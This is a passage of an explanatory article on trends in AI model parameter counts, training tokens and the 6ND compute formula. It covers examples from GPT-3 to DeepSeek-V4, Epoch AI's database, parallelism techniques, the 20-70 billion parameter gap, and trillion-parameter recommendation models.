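# Trends in parameter counts and training dataset sizes of notable AI models

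## Parameters, training tokens and the compute they add up to

The size of an AI model is its number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. A language model's training data is usually measured in tokens, the short pieces that software splits text into before the model processes it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Records of these quantities go back to models of the 1950s. Each has since grown by many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten), but parameters and data have not grown at the same rate.

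*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The newer model has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token, and it was trained on 110 times as many tokens.

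### Parameters, total and active

Most parameters are weights on the connections between neurons, the small processing units that make up a network's layers. If each of 1,024 neurons in one layer connects to each of 4,096 in the next, there are 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most language models since, stacks many such layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a transformer's parameter count as roughly 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion parameters.

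Nearly all of the remaining parameters are in the embedding table. This table has one row of numbers for each entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the row for each token it reads. A lookup involves no multiplication, so these parameters take up memory but add almost nothing to the arithmetic. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, and its table holds some 0.6 billion parameters, well under one percent of the total. In small models the share can be large. *Estimation*, part of the documentation of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, attributes about 62 million of the original 2017 transformer's 213 million parameters to two embedding tables. A model could consist almost entirely of such tables, and its parameter count would then be a poor guide to how much it computes.

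Researchers have not settled on whether to count embedding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, while the 2022 Chinchilla study, which also examined how to scale language models, included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The choice hardly matters for a model of GPT-3's size, but it does matter for the small models on which researchers fit their scaling formulas. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) names this difference in counting as one of the main reasons the two studies arrived at different exponents.

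A dense model such as GPT-3 uses nearly all of its parameters on every token. A mixture of experts, or sparse model, replaces some of its layers with many parallel sub-networks (the experts), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the router picks six of 384 experts in each of these layers, and every token also passes through one additional expert. About 3 percent of the model's parameters are therefore active for any given token. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, while active parameters determine most of the arithmetic. The two numbers are practically the same for a dense model, so there was little reason to distinguish them in older papers.

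### Tokens, in the dataset and in training

A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives an average of about four tokens for every three English words. The text that Kaplan and colleagues used had a similar ratio, with 22.9 billion tokens for 16.2 billion words. The ratio varies with the language and with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so token counts from two developers are only roughly comparable.

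The phrase "trained on 300 billion tokens" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to dataset size or to tokens seen. Dataset size is the number of unique tokens in the training set. Tokens seen is the number the model processed during training, including repeats. One full pass through a dataset is an epoch, so a model trained for four epochs on 100 billion tokens has seen 400 billion.

GPT-3 shows how far the two can diverge, in a direction one might not expect. Its five sources held about 499 billion tokens, so the model saw fewer tokens than its dataset contained. But OpenAI did not draw on the sources evenly. It sampled those it considered better more often, with the result that GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

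| Source | Tokens in dataset | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

By these figures, GPT-3 was trained on roughly 240 billion distinct tokens. So 499, 300 and 240 billion are all defensible answers for how much data GPT-3 had. The compute calculation requires the 300 billion figure, since a repeated token takes as much compute to process as a new one.

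### Deriving C = 6ND

Training a language model consists of two operations repeated over the whole text. In the forward pass, the model takes in tokens and predicts the next one. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the layers to find how changing each parameter would have changed the error.

The forward pass multiplies each active parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. This takes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token.

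For every layer, the backward pass calculates the effect of each weight on the error, which is needed to adjust the weight, and the effect of the layer's inputs on the error, which is needed to continue to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token. Updating the weights also requires arithmetic, but it happens only once per batch, and GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so it adds little per token.

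Two and four make six. With N for active parameters, D for tokens seen and C for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's figure is 3.14 × 10²³, from the same method and an unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes to 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²), or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 31 times as much as GPT-3. Mistakenly using its total of 1.6 trillion parameters instead of the 49 billion active ones would inflate the result by a factor of 33.

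The factor of six does not apply to every model. OpenAI's calculation for T5, an earlier Google model, uses three because one half of T5 reads the input, the other half writes the output, and each token passes through only one half. Convolutional image models apply the same few weights across the whole picture, so each parameter is used in many multiplications per image. For such models, Epoch AI replaces the parameter count in the formula with the number of connections, and multiplies by the number of training examples and epochs.

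An independent check on the result is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Epoch AI does both calculations for Llama 2 70B, a dense model that Meta released in 2023. Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta's 1.72 million chip-hours, at 40 percent of peak speed, give 7.7 × 10²³. The two estimates agree well, but the check is only rough, because large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, which would put the hardware estimate between about 5.8 and 9.7 × 10²³.

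### What the formula leaves out

In attention, a transformer relates each token to the others in its context, the stretch of text it has in view. This takes arithmetic beyond the multiplications by weights, and 6ND omits it. By Kaplan and colleagues' accounting, the ratio of this extra arithmetic to what 6ND counts is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. GPT-3 had a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so the ratio was 2,048 / (12 × 12,288), or about 1.4 percent. With a context of a million tokens and the same design, the extra arithmetic would be nearly seven times what 6ND counts. Developers of long-context models find ways to reduce it. DeepSeek began training DeepSeek-V4-Pro with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, and the model compresses earlier text before attending to it. 6ND therefore probably undercounts the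 model's training compute by far less than a factor of seven, but N and D alone aren't enough to calculate the undercount.

A count of the tokens used in pre-training, the first stage of training, leaves out the growing amount of compute used for reinforcement learning. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well the attempts scored. Generating the attempts takes forward passes, and learning from them takes backward passes. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from this later training alone. If so, N and the pre-training D stayed the same through several generations of products while the compute used to train them rose. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens also cover only pre-training.

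The formula also covers only one successful run. DeepSeek had to roll its training back when the error suddenly spiked, and repeated steps use compute without adding to D. Experiments that never lead to a release use much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year, but it suggests that 6ND is better suited to comparing models than to inferring what a developer spent, since the result could be too low by a factor of ten.

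### Ways of stating growth

Writers on AI trends state growth as a multiple per year, as orders of magnitude (OOM) per year or as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by log₁₀(g) OOM per year and doubles every 12 × log(2) / log(g) months.

According to Epoch AI's page of current findings, *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. The base-10 logarithm of 2.5 is 0.40, so this is growth of 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Since the logarithm of 2 is 0.30, the doubling time is 12 × 0.30 / 0.40, or nine months. Similar doubling times can produce very different growth. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every nine months grows about a hundredfold.

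Multiplying factors is the same as adding their orders of magnitude (OOM). Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, active parameters fell by 0.55 OOM and tokens seen rose by 2.04 OOM, so training compute rose by 1.49 OOM, the same factor of 31 as before.

### The Epoch AI database

Most writers on these trends use Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data describes as the most extensive of its kind. It covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 onward. Where it can, Epoch AI records each model's developer, publication date, parameter count, training dataset size, number of epochs and training compute. It takes this information from the developer's own publications or derives it by the methods above.

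Of 3,731 models, only 2,377 have a parameter count, 1,429 have a figure for training compute and 809 have a number of epochs. Dataset size can't be converted into tokens seen without the number of epochs. Coverage is also uneven over time. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after, and the early ones came mainly from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search.

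Trend studies usually restrict themselves to the models that Epoch AI marks as notable, 1,128 in all. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it

- advanced the state of the art, typically on a recognised benchmark;
- has more than 5,000 citations;
- has more than a million monthly users;
- cost more than $1 million to train, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
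- or has comparable historical significance.

Epoch AI's staff can add other models at their discretion. The criteria have also changed over the years. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an older Epoch AI manual, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion, so "notable models" covers a slightly different set of models in an early study than in a recent one.

Each record has a confidence label. Epoch AI expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of the recorded value 90% of the time for "confident" entries, within a factor of 10 for "likely" entries and within a factor of about 31 for "speculative" entries. Errors of that size can invalidate a comparison between two models, but they affect a trend spanning many orders of magnitude much less, provided they aren't all in the same direction.

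The unit used to measure dataset size depends on the kind of model. Epoch AI counts images for image classifiers, captions for captioning models and timesteps for systems that learn to play games; for video models, the unit may be clips. A million words, enough to fill about ten novels, and a million photographs, a far larger body of material, are therefore both recorded as a million datapoints. Our World in Data's chart *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* warns that systems are directly comparable only within the same domain. The unit for text has also changed, from words in the older manual to tokens in the chart's notes. Counting tokens instead of words makes the same English dataset look about a third larger.

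## Parameter growth from 1950 to 2022 and the race from BERT to PaLM

The first learning systems, in the early 1950s, had around ten parameters. By 2018 a typical notable model had about 30 million. Less than four years later, Google had trained a dense language model with 540 billion.

### The slow trend before 2018

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, fitted a growth rate to 109 notable models from 1952 to 2018. Model size doubled about every 39.7 months, or 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. It grew from ten parameters to 30 million, an increase of six and a half orders of magnitude, which they round up to seven.

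The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits, had about 60,000 parameters. AlexNet, whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom, had about 60 million, a thousandfold increase in 14 years, or a doubling every 17 months. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey of 139 systems, gives a similar doubling time of 18 to 24 months from 2000 to about 2017, estimated by eye from a chart. The slower figure of 39.7 months includes the decades before 2000. About 80 percent of the 238 models that Villalobos and colleagues studied date from after 2010, which leaves fewer than 50 for the first six decades, and they consider the data reliable only for roughly the last ten years.

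Neither study shows a jump in model size around 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that no single algorithmic advance was responsible. Networks had been growing steadily for years, and around 2012 they became large enough to outperform the alternatives.

The trend also describes typical models, but a few early language systems were far larger. Word2Vec, a 2013 Google system that assigns each word a list of numbers, had a version with around 10 billion parameters, nearly all of them in embedding tables. Villalobos and colleagues treat it as an outlier. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2007 model of 300 billion n-grams, which are short word sequences with their frequencies, compiled from two trillion tokens of text. It had more entries than GPT-3 has parameters, and its builders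 used more text than OpenAI did for GPT-3. But it was a table of counts, and such tables become impractical as the sequences get longer.

### Why growth sped up around 2018

Training compute began to grow faster around 2015, about three years before model size did. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the later rise of large language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. Another possible reason is that many of the largest experiments in those years were on games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train than AlexNet but had fewer parameters, because it ran a fairly small network repeatedly on positions from its own games. Moving the largest experiments from games to language would therefore have raised model sizes sharply, even if compute grew no faster than before.

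The transformer made it worthwhile to train larger language models. Most earlier language networks were recurrent. They processed text one token at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, in a few large matrix multiplications. GPUs, the graphics processors used for most AI training, do these multiplications very quickly. Developers had also found that a model could learn most of what it needed by predicting words in ordinary text, so they no longer needed people to label millions of examples.

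The table lists the main dense language models of the next four years.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | about 110 million | – |
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | 340 million | – |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | – |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | 157 billion |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | about 1 trillion |
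| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 157 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion |

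GPT-1 learned to predict the next word of a text, while Google's BERT learned to fill in blanked-out words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They also trained a smaller version, BERT-Base, at the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-1 averaged 75.1, BERT-Base 79.6 and BERT-Large 82.1. The change of method therefore added 4.5 points, and tripling the size added another 2.5.

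GPT-2 had more than four times as many parameters as BERT-Large. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

### Splitting a model across chips

GPT-2 was already slightly too large to train on a single GPU, even though its weights take up only 3 GB at two bytes each and the best GPUs of the time had 32 GB of memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks down what else uses the memory. For each parameter, the GPU stores a two-byte weight and a two-byte gradient, which indicates how to adjust the weight. The optimizer, the part of the training program that makes the adjustments, keeps three more four-byte numbers: a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of its gradient, and a measure of how much the gradient varies. That makes 16 bytes per parameter,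 or 24 GB for GPT-2.

The forward pass also produces intermediate results that must be stored for the backward pass. For GPT-2, these take about 60 GB with 32 passages in a batch. The GPU can discard most of them and recompute them later, which cuts the memory needed to about 8 GB but adds about a third to the computation. In practice, training on a 32 GB GPU ran out of memory at around 1.4 billion parameters.

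Under data parallelism, the standard way to use many GPUs, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Adding GPUs this way speeds up training but does not make room for a larger model, because the whole model must still fit on every GPU.

Nvidia got past the limit with tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs each hold a slice of every large weight matrix. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, chose the slices so that the GPUs seldom have to wait for one another. Part of each transformer layer consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them:

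1. They cut the first matrix into blocks of columns. Each GPU can then compute some of the intermediate values completely and apply the function to them on its own.
2. They cut the second matrix into matching blocks of rows, so that each GPU's values feed straight into its own slice.
3. Each GPU ends up with a partial sum. Only now do the GPUs exchange data and add the sums together.

Attention is just as easy to divide, because its units, called heads, work independently. Each layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Nvidia spread each copy of its 8.3-billion-parameter model over eight GPUs and ran 64 copies side by side. The 512 GPUs together reached 76 percent of the speed of 512 GPUs working independently.

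Adding parameters did not always improve a model. When Shoeybi and colleagues enlarged BERT, its results got worse. Larger versions improved only after the researchers moved the layer normalization steps, which keep values inside the network within a steady range.

To train T5-11B, Google also divided the model's layers across chips. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) treats every task as turning one text into another, so a translation request, for example, begins with "translate English to German".

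Tensor parallelism works well only over the very fast links inside a single server, because the GPUs have to exchange data several times in every layer. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, each GPU reached less than 5 percent of its peak speed. Their alternative, ZeRO, removes the duplication in data parallelism. Dividing storage of the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter among many GPUs cuts each GPU's memory use from 16 bytes per parameter to little more than four, and dividing the gradients as well cuts it to little more than two. If the GPUs also divide the weights and fetch them from each other when needed, memory per GPU falls in proportion to the number of GPUs. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, or 16 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs. A dense model of that size would therefore have fitted on existing hardware in 2019, but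 Rajbhandari and colleagues noted that training it could take more than a year.

Microsoft used part of this method for its 17-billion-parameter model. *Turing-NLG* reports that ZeRO let the company split each copy of the model over four GPUs instead of 16, and train with 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 that Nvidia's software alone would have needed.

### GPT-3 and its competitors

By early 2020, there was some reason to think that making models larger was becoming less effective. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, Megatron-LM scored 66.5 percent and Turing-NLG, with twice the parameters, scored 68.0 percent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* quotes critics who concluded from this small gain that expanding hardware and datasets by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

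OpenAI enlarged the model tenfold anyway. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's error falls smoothly as the model grows, so OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to see whether the pattern would continue, and it largely did. GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent on LAMBADA, and 86.4 percent when its prompt included some solved examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that one participant in a discussion of GPT-3 among researchers said the improvement with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

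To fit GPT-3 into memory, OpenAI split both its individual matrices and its stack of layers across GPUs. Splitting the layers is called pipeline parallelism. Each GPU or server holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. Only the results at the boundaries have to travel, so slower connections between servers are good enough. However, the later stages are idle until the first results reach them, and the early stages are idle at the end. Developers reduce this idle time by sending the batch through in small pieces. With m pieces and p stages, the pipeline reaches m / (m + p − 1) of its ideal speed. For 35 stages, this is about 80 percent with 140 pieces and 89 percent with 280.

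Larger dense models followed from April 2021, when a Chinese team published PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters. Jurassic-1, released in August by the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had only 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG reached 530 billion in October. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) counts 20 bytes of memory per parameter, because the team also kept a higher-precision copy of each gradient. Training the model therefore needed more than 10 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results.

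Most of the growth since BERT came from wider layers. BERT-Large has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, while Megatron-Turing NLG has 105 layers and a width of 20,480. Parameter count grows with the number of layers and the square of the width, so the extra layers account for a factor of about 4.4 and the extra width for a factor of 400. By the formula 12 × (width)², a single layer of Megatron-Turing NLG has about 5 billion parameters, more than three times as many as all of GPT-2. At 20 bytes per parameter, one layer takes up 100 GB, too much for one of the developers' 80 GB GPUs. They therefore split each layer across the eight GPUs of a server and connected 35 servers in a pipeline, with three layers on each server. One copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs, and data parallelism allowed several copies to train at once. With eight copies on 2,240 GPUs, each batch of 3.9 million tokens took 60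 seconds. At that rate, training on 270 billion tokens takes about seven weeks.

DeepMind's Gopher, at 280 billion parameters, was never the largest dense model. Rae and colleagues report that its weights and optimizer state took up 2.5 terabytes, while each core of the TPUs, Google's AI chips, had 16 GB of memory. The total was only about ten bytes per parameter because they stored the weights solely in a less precise two-byte format, which they later found reduced performance somewhat. The links between TPUs were fast enough that tensor and data parallelism slowed training by only 10 percent, so they needed pipelines only to connect separate groups of 1,024 chips.

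Google trained PaLM without pipelines. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) describes a run on 6,144 newer TPUs in two groups, each of which trained a full copy of the model on its own share of the batch. The chips reached 57.8 percent of their peak speed, the highest figure at the time for a language model of this scale. The GPUs used for Megatron-Turing NLG reached about 40 percent of theirs.

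These later increases in parameter count improved performance unevenly. Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but without examples in the prompt it scored 76.6 percent on LAMBADA, compared with 76.2 for GPT-3 and 74.5 for Gopher. The difference was much larger on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, where Megatron-Turing NLG scored 78.2 percent and GPT-3 scored 60.5. PaLM beat the earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks, though Google had also trained it on far more text than Microsoft and Nvidia used for Megatron-Turing NLG.

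### Larger models, but not much more text

From Megatron-LM to Megatron-Turing NLG, the parameter count grew 64-fold, while the number of tokens seen in training grew 1.7-fold. Of the five models in the table from GPT-3 onwards, four saw between 270 and 300 billion tokens and the other saw 780 billion. The earlier Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG saw even fewer. Nvidia trained Megatron-LM for 300,000 steps, each using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, and Microsoft copied this schedule for Turing-NLG. T5-11B, also an earlier model, saw about a trillion tokens.

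Developers kept token counts low on purpose, not because they lacked text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that OpenAI followed the analysis by Kaplan and colleagues in training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. OpenAI noted that Common Crawl alone held nearly a trillion words, enough to train GPT-3 without repeating any text, although much of it was of poor quality. DeepMind had collected about 2.35 trillion tokens for Gopher and used 12.8 percent of them.

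PaLM departed from this pattern. It has only 2 percent more parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG but was trained on almost three times as many tokens, so nearly all of the additional training compute came from using more data.

### How fast did models grow?

From GPT-1 to PaLM, the parameter count of the largest dense language model grew by a factor of about 4,900 in 46 months, doubling every 3.8 months. Growth slowed sharply after GPT-3. In the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, the record rose by a factor of about 1,600, doubling every 2.2 months. In the nearly two years from GPT-3 to PaLM, it rose by a factor of 3.1, doubling about every 14 months.

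The best-known estimate for the period covers all kinds of notable models, including image models, game-playing systems and sparse models. Villalobos and colleagues fitted four trends:

| Models | Number | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 39.7 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 4.0 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below the parameter gap | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
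| 2018 to 2022, above the parameter gap | 27 | no growth | 0.00 |

The paper and its blog version differ slightly. In the blog version, Villalobos and colleagues count 237 models, but the rows of both tables add up to 238. The paper's main estimates of the first two doubling times are 39.1 and 4.2 months, while the blog version uses the middle values of the uncertainty ranges, 39.7 and 4.0 months. Both pairs of estimates put growth after 2018 at roughly ten times the earlier rate.

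The discrepancy in total growth after 2018 is larger, with the paper's abstract giving five orders of magnitude and the blog version four. Both tables give a range from 30 million to 2 trillion parameters, or 4.8 orders of magnitude, which agrees with the abstract. The fitted slope of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year gives only 3.6 over four years, which is closer to the blog version. The range probably overstates the growth because it compares a typical model in 2018 with one near the top in 2022. The original transformer, released a year before 2018, already had 213 million parameters, far more than 30 million. A model with 2 trillion parameters is nearly four times the size of PaLM, so it must be a sparse model or a recommendation system. About four orders of magnitude is therefore the better figure for the typical notable model.

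An R² of 0.31 means that publication date accounts for 31 percent of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale). The other 69 percent is variation around the trend line, since researchers in 2021 were still publishing small models alongside those with hundreds of billions of parameters. With 129 models, the uncertainty range for the doubling time is still fairly narrow, at 3.5 to 4.3 months. But that range assumes a single exponential trend, and the split suggests that this assumption is wrong. Models below the gap doubled in size every eight months, while those above it did not grow at all. Much of the four-month rate comes from the sudden appearance of a group of very large models in 2020, and a one-time jump should not be extrapolated. Extended to the end of 2026, the single trend would pass a quadrillion parameters, several hundred times the total size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

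Villalobos and colleagues warn that dividing 238 models by both date and size risks overfitting, and the flat trend above the gap is based on 27 models. Some of the earliest were large sparse models such as Google's Switch, which pull the later part of the trend down, but the trend for language models above the gap is still flat without them. The record-setting dense models grew only threefold after GPT-3, and several other models from the same period were no larger than GPT-3.

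### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Derek Jones, a software researcher, first noticed that hardly any models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. To test whether chance could explain this, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that model sizes scatter randomly around an exponential trend, simulated the dataset 10,000 times and measured the widest gap in each simulation. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, although 10,000 simulations cannot directly measure a probability that small. When they repeated the test with only language models, where the gap occurs, the probability was 2 percent. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but this is much weaker evidence against it, particularly because Jones had noticed the gap before anyone tested for it.

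At least two models fell within the gap but are missing from the dataset. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic did not meet the dataset's criteria, and Google's 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM is absent because the dataset includes only the largest model from each paper.

Villalobos and colleagues favour two explanations. One is the difficulty of parallelism. A server with 8 or 16 GPUs can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Larger models have to be split across several servers, which takes a good deal of engineering, and a developer who has done that work gains little by stopping at 30 billion. The arithmetic is plausible, since 20 billion parameters at 16 bytes each need 320 GB, and sixteen 32 GB GPUs have 512 GB. However, when Villalobos and colleagues asked developers how they chose their model sizes, none named this threshold as a major factor. EleutherAI,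 a volunteer research group, did give a related reason for stopping at 20 billion, that a trained model of that size can still run on one GPU.

The other explanation is competition with GPT-3. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any dense language model before it, so a developer who wanted the best results in text generation had to build something of similar size, while everyone else could work on cheaper models for other purposes. The list of models fits this explanation well, since most of those above the gap set records for generating English or Chinese text, while those below it include speech recognisers, Arabic and Japanese models, and tests of new algorithms. Villalobos and colleagues consider this the better-supported explanation, but point out that Word2Vec was an equally large jump and no gap followed it. They suggest that GPT-3 was different because it was much more expensive to train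 and researchers by then had scaling laws to justify the cost.

They expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it soon began to fill. The largest Llama model Meta released in February 2023 had 65 billion parameters.

### Dense models larger than PaLM

PaLM was the largest dense language model of its time, but at least one published dense model has since exceeded it. *52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes Tele-FLM-1T, a 1.08-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom. CofeAI's *Tele-FLM-1T* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers the weights under an open licence.

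Li and colleagues could not afford to train a model of this size from scratch. They started with 52 billion parameters and enlarged the model twice during training, first to 102 billion and then to one trillion. Each time, they initially multiplied the new parts by zero so that the model's output stayed the same, then gradually raised the multiplier to one. They copied the weights for new layers from existing ones.

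Tele-FLM-1T was trained on 2 trillion tokens at its first size, 300 billion at its second and 15.7 billion at its full size, where it had about one token for every 70 parameters. Its developers had no budget left for a full set of benchmarks and could not compare it with a model trained at full size from the beginning. Tele-FLM-1T has twice as many parameters as PaLM, but by the 6ND formula its training at full size took about 4 percent as much compute as PaLM's.

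## Trillion-parameter recommendation models and early mixtures of experts

When PaLM set a record for dense language models in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, other kinds of models were already larger. Meta had described a 12-trillion-parameter recommendation model, Google had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter mixture of experts, and a Chinese team had run a 174-trillion-parameter model on a supercomputer. PaLM still took far more compute to train than the Meta and Google models, which used only a small part of their parameters on each example. The 174-trillion-parameter run was only a test of capacity.

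### How an embedding table gets so large

A recommendation model predicts how likely someone is to click on an advertisement, watch a video or buy a product. Much of its input consists of identifiers, such as a user's account number and the ID numbers of the last hundred videos they watched. These numbers have no inherent meaning, so the model keeps embedding tables with a row of learned values for every user, video or category. GPT-3's embedding table has only about 50,000 rows, but a large internet platform has billions of users and posts.

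An embedding table with 10 billion rows of 128 numbers has 1.28 trillion parameters and takes up 2.56 TB at two bytes each. Suppose one training example looks up 100 rows, and the model adds them together and passes the result to a neural network with 10 million weights. The lookups fetch 12,800 numbers, a hundred-millionth of the table, and adding them takes about 13,000 operations. The network needs about 20 million operations for the forward pass and 40 million for the backward pass. Applying the 6ND formula to all 1.28 trillion parameters would give 7.7 trillion operations per example, about 128,000 times too many. Doubling the number of rows would double the parameter count and the memory, but each example would still take about 60 million operations.

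Each training example also changes only the rows it looks up. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a training system from Kwai, a Chinese short-video company, that uses this. Many machines update the tables without waiting for one another, because two of them rarely change the same row at the same time. They update the neural network in step, because every example changes all of its weights. On Kwai's own data, this method was as accurate as updating everything in step and processed examples 3.8 times as fast. When the machines also updated the network without waiting, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, which Kwai considered unacceptable for a commercial system.

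### Deployed models and capacity tests

*Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for three of Meta's deep learning recommendation models (DLRMs).

| Parameters | Operations per example | Embedding tables | Layers in the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 332 billion | 60 million | hundreds | 43 |
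| 793 billion | 638 million | thousands | 20 |
| 12 trillion | 5 million | tens | 7 |

Meta's model is the largest but does the least arithmetic. Nearly all of its parameters are in a few tables, each with about 10 billion rows and 256 columns, or 2.56 trillion parameters. Five such tables would account for the whole model. GPT-3 has about a seventieth as many parameters, but its forward pass on a single token takes some 350 billion operations, 70,000 times as many as Meta's model needs for an example.

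Meta trained the 12-trillion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, which processed up to 1.7 million examples a second. At that rate, a year of training would have used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.3 percent of GPT-3's training compute, assuming the 5 million operations per example cover only the forward pass.

It is less clear how far this model was a working product. Mudigere and colleagues describe all three models as deployed in production, but they also used the largest to test how big a model their prototype cluster could hold. At the usual four bytes per parameter, plus four more for the optimizer, it would have needed 96 TB, but the cluster had 28 TB. They reduced this to 24 TB by storing each parameter in two bytes and keeping one optimizer value per row instead of one per parameter. They report the resulting training speed, but they demonstrate prediction quality only for the 793-billion-parameter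 model.

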